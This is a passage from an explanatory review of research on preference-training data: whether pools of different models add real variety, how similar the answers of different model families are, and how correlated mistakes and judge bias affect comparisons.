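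However, some of the benefit did not depend on particular mistakes. Incorrect programs paired with the wrong prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, by up to 1.3 points, and so did programs with their tokens shuffled. The student improved, but this looks more like learning from surface features than from errors.

The experiment challenges the idea that a model's own failures are the most useful ones to reject. It also shows that a large difference between the sources of the chosen and rejected answers doesn't necessarily ruin training, at least when the answers in every pair really differ in correctness. It doesn't test pairs that come entirely from the student, because GPT-4o always wrote the chosen answer.

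### What one model never writes

One weakness of sampling a single model repeatedly is that all its answers can share the same error. If the model has learned that wool can take hot water, every answer may recommend it, and then no comparison will include the correct advice. Pan and colleagues proved a strict version of this objection, in which an answer that never appears in the comparisons gains no probability from DPO. In real networks, training on some answers changes the probability of others, so a missing answer can still become more likely, but only as a side effect, because no comparison favors it.

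More samples help when a good answer is merely rare. If the model recommends cold water in 2% of its answers, a set of four samples will include that advice about 8% of the time, and a set of 64 about 73% of the time. If it does so in only one of every 10,000 answers, even a set of 64 will include it less than 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a general benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, suggest that this may matter. Models trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own averaged 52%, against 46% for models trained only on their own answers, and all six models scored higher with GPT-4o's answers. The test may partly reward GPT-4o's caution, so the models may not have learned new facts. Models trained on answers from the 11-model pool, which included GPT-4o, also averaged 46%. Including a better-informed model in the pool helps little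 if the judge doesn't pick its answers for what it knows.

Using one model does not guarantee that style is neutral either. Its answers still vary in length and layout, and a judge may favour the longer ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes filtering pairs by length for this reason, even though both answers in each pair came from the model under training.

### Variety of style and variety of substance

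Advocates of pools and advocates of single models give different advice, but both found that training went badly when one source supplied all the chosen answers and another supplied all the rejected ones. A pool with a fair judge weakens the link between style and label because each model writes both chosen and rejected answers, while a single model weakens it because both answers in a pair have much the same style. Neither approach ensures that the two answers recommend different things.

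| Two answers about the wool rug | What the pair can teach |
|---|---|
| Both recommend hot water, and the chosen one has headings | Use headings |
| Only the chosen one recommends cold water, and the layouts match | Recommend cold water |
| Only the chosen one recommends cold water, and only it has headings | Either lesson, or both |
| Both recommend hot water in the same layout | Very little |

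A pool can easily produce the ambiguous pair. If the only model that gives the right advice about wool is also the one that often uses headings, each of its wins reinforces both the advice and the headings. The student can separate the two only if that model's answers with headings also lose on other prompts that are similar enough.

This distinction helps explain why a model's own answers can work well for safety, maths and coding. The models in the safety experiment had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they could probably either refuse a harmful request or comply with it. Several samples from one model would often include both refusals and compliant answers, in much the same style. Likewise, a model that solves a maths problem half the time produces both right and wrong solutions. In creative writing, though, the model may hardly ever write some of the answers that people would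 like best, such as the one-line condolence note.

A developer can sometimes change the substance of a response while keeping its style. The *Index SLM Technical Report* did this for safety by instructing the model to refuse, then using the refusal as the chosen answer and the model's ordinary reply as the rejected one. The method works for refusals because the developers know what behaviour is missing and the model can already produce it. It would be harder to use for a misconception that nobody had noticed.

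Variety is therefore worth having when the responses differ in the properties the model is supposed to learn. A developer could run the test that Curci and colleagues proposed for spurious features, and also count how many pairs differ in correctness or safety and how often the better answer is preferred.

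## How alike the answers of different model families are

A pool of models can supply a missing alternative only if its members write different things. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of the question. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. Such queries, like a request for a motto or a metaphor, have many good answers. They put 100 of the queries to more than 70 models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that leave much of the wording to chance.

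### What the similarity score measures

To compare so many answers, the researchers used an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and their average score measures how much a model repeats itself on one query.

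That average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same query from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The most similar pair was DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o close behind. Some answers matched word for word. For a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same motto, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

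Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not add real variety if the models' training overlapped. If they are right, adding more models to a pool is a poor way to find alternatives the pool is missing.

### How similar different ideas look

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated queries are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same query share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a tone, so they will score well above 0.2 even if they make quite different points.

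"Similar Models, Shared Blind Spots" measured the similarity between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The answers came from 43 of the original models and were shared by Jiang's team. They were sorted into ideas in two ways. Claude Fable 5 read and labelled answers to 15 queries, and a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings of answers to 50 queries. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

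| Pairs of answers to the same query | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, labelled by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by the algorithm | 61% | 32% |
| Any two answers from one model | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from the original study's test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the apparent sameness therefore arises simply because the two texts answer the same question, but not all of it does, because pairs in the last row exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

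That excess is evidence that a model repeats itself, because both answers in those pairs come from the same model. The evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker. Their average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers with different ideas also score about 0.71, so the least similar models may have been no more alike than that. The most similar models probably did share ideas. The baseline is also limited because it uses only answers written by models. If all models write in the same style, that style raises the scores of different-idea pairs too.

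The original paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to and found one dominant metaphor with a long tail of others. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver. In 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used the river, 4.5% the thief, and only 3.3% weaving. (An answer could use more than one.)

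The less common answers matter for preference data. If four answers are drawn at random from the original pool, there is a 34% chance that at least one doesn't use the river metaphor. In the newer pool the chance is 58%. A judge who prefers a different metaphor would therefore often have one to pick. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so other topics should offer more choice.

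An average similarity can't show whether a pool contains a small share of answers that differ from the rest. Suppose two answers with the same metaphor have an average similarity of 0.83, and two with different metaphors average 0.70. If 90% of answers use the river metaphor and the rest each use a different one, the overall average is about 0.805. A pool in which every answer uses the river metaphor, but with slightly more varied wording, could have the same average. Yet 19% of random pairs in the first pool offer a choice of metaphor, compared with none in the second.

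Neither paper includes human answers to the same queries. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might use it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the critique. The revision softens some of the wording but still describes two clusters and calls for solutions "at the model training level". It doesn't add human-written answers or a comparison between different ideas.

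### Models compared with people

Other studies include human answers, though mostly to simpler tasks. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models from seven companies, so that no two came from the same family. The table gives the average similarity between two people's answers and between two models' answers. These scores come from a different embedding model, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

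| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| The same, counting only one-word uses | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every task. The gap is smaller but still large in the one-word row, where there is little room for a shared sentence style. The models' uses for objects scored slightly higher for originality than people's, but different models tended to have the same original ideas. A system prompt that asked for bold, novel answers and promised $200 for the best score reduced the models' similarity on the first task from 0.54 to 0.42, still well above the human figure.

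Five Llama models gave answers about as similar to one another as those from different companies' models, although the test was too weak to rule out a small effect of family. If that holds generally, replacing some of UltraFeedback's LLaMA-family models with other companies' models might have added few new ideas.

The similarity may also be growing. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the object task and Jiang's 100 everyday queries to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared each model only with models from other providers released around the same time. Average similarity rose from about 0.50 to more than 0.60 on the object task, but only from about 0.66 to just under 0.68 on Jiang's queries. Both trends held however the researchers chose the model to represent each provider, but the second is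 small, and each model answered each prompt only once.

Average similarity doesn't say which human answers are missing. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this directly. For a set of human answers $H$ and a set of model answers $M$, they defined coverage as

$$\frac{\text{number of answers in } H \text{ within distance } \varepsilon \text{ of some answer in } M}{\text{number of answers in } H}$$

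where distance is again a matter of embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ comes from how close human answers typically are to their neighbours. They then put a second, equally large set of human answers in place of $M$ to see how well people cover one another.

At the more varied of two sampling settings, five open models covered on average 50% of people's uses for objects, 55% of their lists of unrelated words, and 53% of passages from Harry Potter fan fiction. People covered 89% in all three cases. Almost everything the models wrote was close to something a person had written, but they kept to the middle of the human range and missed more at its edges. In the fan fiction, for example, a model tended to miss passages that were written in fragments or had characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

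Yang and colleagues also pooled the models. Each added model reached fewer new human answers than the one before, and the whole pool covered less than a single human sample, despite holding more answers. This is probably the most direct evidence that a larger pool doesn't fill every gap. The models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters, so a pool of the strongest current models might do better. Also, two passages within distance $\varepsilon$ have similar embeddings but don't necessarily express the same idea.

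Numerical answers avoid that problem. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for figures such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Nearly all the models answered 24. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models agreed more with one another.

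The models' shared answer was sometimes far from the usual human one. When people and models were asked what share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features, the median answer was 15% for people and 5% for models. A judge who thinks 15% is right would seldom see that figure in these models' answers, which clustered closely around 5%. The models agreed much less on how long a government may detain an immigrant before deportation, where their median answer was 90 days and the human median was 10.

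*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in ratings of how strongly people from different cultures would express feelings such as friendliness. The ratings of two models had an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.47 between a model's ratings and people's.

### Same ideas, different styles

Some of this agreement is appropriate. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight kinds according to which differences between answers matter. If someone asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, every answer should be the same. If someone asks for the number of divisors of 196, the result should be the same but the method may vary. Riddles should vary in content, and advice should vary in point of view. An average over a mixed set of prompts combines these kinds, so a high agreement score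 may partly reflect models getting the same facts right.

Eleven annotators judged 105 pairs of answers to test whether embeddings agree with people about which differences are meaningful. Embedding distance correlated fairly well with the annotators' majority verdict overall, at about 0.8, but the correlation was only 0.43 on factual questions with one right answer. A language model that was told which differences mattered for each kind of prompt reached 0.90 or more. The study was small, with 15 pairs for each kind of prompt.

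Models whose answers contain similar ideas may still be easy to tell apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts, trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each answer, and reports very high accuracy for many combinations of models. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the accuracy, which means much of the difference between models must lie in which words they use.

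Answers that differ in style but share most of their ideas are a problem for preference training. They contain plenty of clues to authorship, which Curci and colleagues worried a model could use as a shortcut, but fewer of the differences the model is supposed to learn from.

### Where the sameness comes from

People often blame preference tuning for this narrowing. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes it as particularly common in models trained with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), essays people wrote with such models varied less than essays they wrote with base models, which have had only pretraining.

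A small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives an answer. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty weights each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose half of a model's metaphors for time use a river, and the reward model scores those 0.2 points higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a river rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share goes from 50% to 88%.

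Reward models may well have such slight preferences where people have none. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs, then checked these judgements against scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality and when annotators disagreed. Part of the first drop is expected, because nearly equal average ratings leave little variation to correlate with. But a reward model still has to score each answer, and if it consistently scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will favour that one.

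However, the sameness seems to start before preference tuning. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled answers to Jiang's 100 queries from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models after each stage of tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most queries. DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Largely the same queries had the most uniform answers at each stage.

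Different ideas can also score 0.7, so the metaphor experiments, which counted ideas directly, are better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format but avoided the topics being tested. The model still developed clear favourite metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, which it can't have copied from the fine-tuning data.

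Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic. The added metaphor then appeared in 48% to 92% of answers when it was the model's existing favourite, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common choice. The model didn't pick up a new food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, at all from one example. It began to use the sandwich metaphor only after five to seven copies. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences from pretraining but doesn't usually create new ones.

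Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, produced varied metaphors when they only had to complete a sentence. Their metaphors became much more uniform when the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might. The table gives each model's most common metaphor and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
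| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A model can give repetitive answers that differ from those of other models. On time, Llama and Olmo were each very repetitive, but a pool of the two would often have given a judge both a river and a thief to choose between. On doubt, each model was less repetitive, but the most common answer was the same for all three, so adding models to the pool would have increased variety less.

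These results don't rule out preference tuning as a cause of the narrowing. The base model can also produce varied metaphors, and something in later training makes the chatbot normally produce a narrower range. Kirk and colleagues, whom Schaeffer and colleagues cite, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety more than supervised fine-tuning did. The metaphor experiments also cover only one task and five topics, with small models. When the researchers gave base models examples about nature, the models' own metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog, so the most common metaphors can change.

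A third explanation is that models learn from each other's answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why models from different companies share whole phrases, and it would also fit the rise in similarity since 2023. But neither study tested it. Patel and colleagues say they can't tell from their trend whether the cause is this kind of learning, shared training data or shared methods.

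The evidence from base models doesn't rule out this explanation. By the time developers trained Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the public web already contained a lot of text written by chatbots, so a preference learned in pretraining may have originally come from another model. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to become repetitive, and Fortier and colleagues suspect this is because it had seen more chatbot-style text. But the river and the thief are also old human clichés, which a model could have picked up from books.

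The most plausible explanation is that pretraining gives a model its favourite answers and later training makes the model rely on them more. It is still unclear how much of the pretraining text has to come from other models for this to happen. A developer who takes more varied preference pairs from the same chatbots may get only a modest improvement, because the chatbots' answers had already become less varied before they wrote the pairs.

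### Alike in wording, in idea and in error

A similarity score responds to both wording and ideas, and answers can be alike in one but not the other. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey in which people and language models answered the same question about how drone operators should handle their data. The models' answers were more uniformly worded and more similar to one another (0.54, against 0.35 for people's answers), but a typical model answer touched on four themes, while a typical human answer had one. Even so, people asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often as the models did.

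Wording can also vary a lot while the ideas hardly change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the embeddings' spread rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. This count is rough because the labelling model couldn't classify many of the poetic answers. Llama's river metaphors in the base-model test had an average similarity of only 0.69, slightly below the median for answers with different ideas.

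Embedding similarity is an even less direct measure of whether models make the same errors. Suppose two answers about the wool rug are identical except that one says to soak it in cold water and the other says hot. An embedding model would probably score the pair close to 1, although only the cold-water answer is right. If two models both wrongly recommended hot water, but one wrote a numbered list and the other told a story about a spilled glass at a dinner party, the similarity of their answers would be lower.

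A high similarity score is a reason to look for missing alternatives, especially in writing and advice, but it's weak evidence of a shared flaw. If all the models recommend cold water, for example, their answers are equally similar whether cold or hot water is correct, so finding a flaw requires checking them against the right answer.

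## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are easiest to check for on questions with known answers. A researcher can mark each model's answers right or wrong and then see whether two models fail on the same questions.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which two models agree, but accurate models often agree because they are both right. If two models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is 25%. By this measure, a pool of newer, more accurate models would look more alike than a pool of older ones, whether or not their mistakes had become more similar.

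Researchers who compare image classifiers with people correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It takes how often two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the amount that their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the largest excess possible. However, it counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. It also ignores confidence, so a model that gives an option 51% looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a replacement called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

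$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$ of question $x$. If every question has $n$ options, the agreement expected from unrelated mistakes is

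$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers the cases in which both are right, and the second covers those in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as much as unrelated mistakes would make them.

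Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, are certain of every answer, and each get 80 right. Then $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653.

| Where the two models' mistakes fall | Same option chosen | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 80% | 1 | 0.42 |
| As much overlap as chance would give | 65% | 0 | 0 |
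| Entirely different questions | 60% | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The difference between the first two rows matters a lot for preference data. If two models both get the wool rug wrong, but one recommends hot water and the other bleach, a judge at least has two different answers to choose between.

Greater confidence can raise CAPA scores. If a model assigns 60% probability to the right option on every two-option question, two identical copies of it score 0, because the formula treats each copy as picking its answer at random with those probabilities. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so growing confidence probably doesn't explain their results.

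### The same wrong answers

Another way to avoid the accuracy problem is to look only at questions that both models got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to such questions. They used published answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard of open models. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

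Models that err independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 75% of the models that err choose the same one of three wrong options, and the rest split evenly between the other two, then two models that err independently will match 59% of the time. So the HELM result doesn't show that the models picked up their mistakes from each other or from the same text. The cause hardly matters for a preference pool, since the judge sees the same wrong answer twice either way.

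Tempting wrong options can't easily explain every shared mistake. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

They also estimated which factors go with a high rate of matching mistakes. On HELM, a shared company added 2.2 percentage points to the rate, much less than accuracy did. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their mistakes matched 13.5 points more often than an average pair's. On Hugging Face, where many models are retrained versions of others, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture 7.6, both more than the 5.0 added by the same increase in accuracy.

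Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, so that models descended from one another wouldn't drive the result. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA, both on hard exam questions and on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, the kind used to write preference data.

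### When the judge would have made the same mistake

A judge can share mistakes with the models it judges. Kim and colleagues studied the simplest case, using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. A wrong answer is then marked correct if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer is marked wrong if the judge got the question wrong. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

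Goel and colleagues tested a more common kind of judging. They removed the options from 8,707 multiple-choice exam questions and had 39 models answer in their own words. Nine judge models then marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. The researchers measured each judge's similarity to each model separately, using the original multiple-choice questions.

Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between CAPA and the marks. Some of this correlation reflected accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama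 model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% to 41%).

Developers often try to avoid favouritism by picking a judge from outside the pool, but this may not be enough if the favouritism depends on shared mistakes. The judges here marked answers one at a time. The same bias would do the most harm when a judge compares two answers and only one contains a mistake the judge also makes, because the judge would tend to prefer the mistaken answer.

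Overlap also seems to limit what one model can learn from another's labels. In weak-to-strong training, a small model tuned for a task labels examples, and a larger model trains on the labels. Goel and colleagues tried 12 combinations of small and large models on 15 language tasks. The large models' average score rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training, surpassing the small models' 79.2%.

The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of that correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between the models. With that gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

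To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the large models on the true labels. On test questions that these versions got wrong and the small supervisor got right, the students trained by the supervisor were right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge the supervisor had and the student lacked, although two training runs of one model will give different answers to some questions anyway. The evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and none of it involved preference pairs. Still, a judge whose gaps differ from the student's seems worth trying.

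### How much a different family helps

If models from one company share mistakes, mixing companies ought to help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much. In their set-up, two models judge the same claims, and the failure of interest is that both accept a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, then

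$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that unrelated errors would produce, and the second is the extra that comes from correlation.

They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. To compare families, they read each model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its text, using a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true claims from false ones. With a mass-mean probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a logistic probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

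The formula explains why so little changed. The table applies it to some invented error rates.

| Error rates of the two models | Error correlation | Both wrong | Better model's errors that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 20% and 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% | 46% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% | 45% |

Cutting one model's error rate from 20% to 15% reduces joint failures about as much as choosing a model from a different family does. Pairing models from different families also tended to bring in a weaker model, because two of the five families had only one model each and those two were less accurate than average. Without those two models, joint acceptance fell from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across families with mass-mean probes, and stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes. The mass-mean difference was no longer statistically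 significant among models of similar size. Joint acceptance for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring two particular models than by checking who made them.

Accuracy was also the reason that probes did better than text. When Gorbett and colleagues compared them at equal rates of "true" verdicts, two models' text verdicts were both wrong on 13.3% of false claims, and their mass-mean probes were both wrong on 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement was in $p_1 p_2$, the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

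Better models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often. In the table's last row, errors are the most correlated, but joint failures are the rarest because both models are wrong less often. When one model is wrong, though, the other is more likely to be wrong too. A pool of such models would write fewer bad answers, but its comparisons would expose a smaller share of them.

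Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

### Catching shared errors without an answer key

All these measurements require knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, and it can't be higher than the true rate of joint false acceptance.

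Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In some or all of the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks exactly like two models agreeing on the truth.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better use of the verdicts would raise the floor. Swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared error into a shared correct answer without changing any verdict. Their method would therefore miss the most worrying version of the wool rug example, in which every model is consistently wrong, accepting that hot water is safe for wool and rejecting that it is unsafe.

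The floor caught between 30% and 78% of joint false acceptances for text verdicts, depending on the claims and again matched to the probes' rate of "true" verdicts, and between 5% and 77% for probes. A model trained to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the floor can fall towards zero while the shared errors remain. The floor also depends on no pair containing two true claims, because accepting both would then be correct.

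Low confidence can also help identify shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and selected the 10% that the less confident probe came closest to rejecting. About 23% of these were false, compared with 10% of all the jointly accepted claims. A developer with a small budget for expert checking could start with these low-confidence claims.

### When every model fails

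For a shared flaw in a pool of 17 models, the relevant measure is how often they all fail together. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise figures can't reveal this. For example, three models, A, B and C, might each get two of four questions wrong. The table shows which models fail on each question in two different cases.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
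|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A and B | A and C | B and C | none |
| Second case | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each model is right half the time and any two models fail together on exactly one question, so every pairwise measure of whether models fail together is the same. But in the first case each question is answered correctly by at least one model, while in the second all three models fail on a quarter of the questions.

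Chen measured joint failure directly in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models failed on 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The prediction was accurate for two models but fell further below the observed rate as the pool grew. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on 7.9%.

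Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Some of the seventeen may also be errors in the automatic marking. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for models of this generation on this kind of problem.

Whether the questions included answer options made a large difference. When Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When he removed the options from 79 questions in the same set and used a smaller pool, every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%). We would expect this difference from guessing, because if 52 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, at least one is almost certain to be right. Models aren't given options when they write answers for preference data, so multiple-choice tests probably understate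 how often a whole pool fails.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a subject far from the usual English-language exams. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

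Manrique and colleagues are a little harsh in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, and it beat 11 of the 15. Voting would be useful to someone who didn't know which model was best. The vote lost to Gemini partly because the models shared mistakes and partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong ones'. Chen found something similar when three models of unequal quality voted. On average, the vote did worse than the best of the three.

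At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but random guessing by 15 models would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group collectively knows the answers. When the models had to write their answers to other legal questions, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

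They also report that models group together by capability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the finding that accuracy can matter more than family, but it's weak support because they measured raw agreement, which includes questions both models got right. Gemini and Opus were right on 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions, so the two models had to agree on at least 77% of them, however different their mistakes were.

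Chen's maths results are more encouraging than the voting results for using a pool of models to write responses. In total, 94.8% of the problems were solved by at least one model, which means the other models solved about two thirds of those that the best one missed. The problems had no answer options to guess from. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, against 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three answers was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate when they came from different models. Sampling one model repeatedly, as some preference recipes do, is therefore less likely to produce a right answer alongside a wrong one.

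### Behaviour that differs widely

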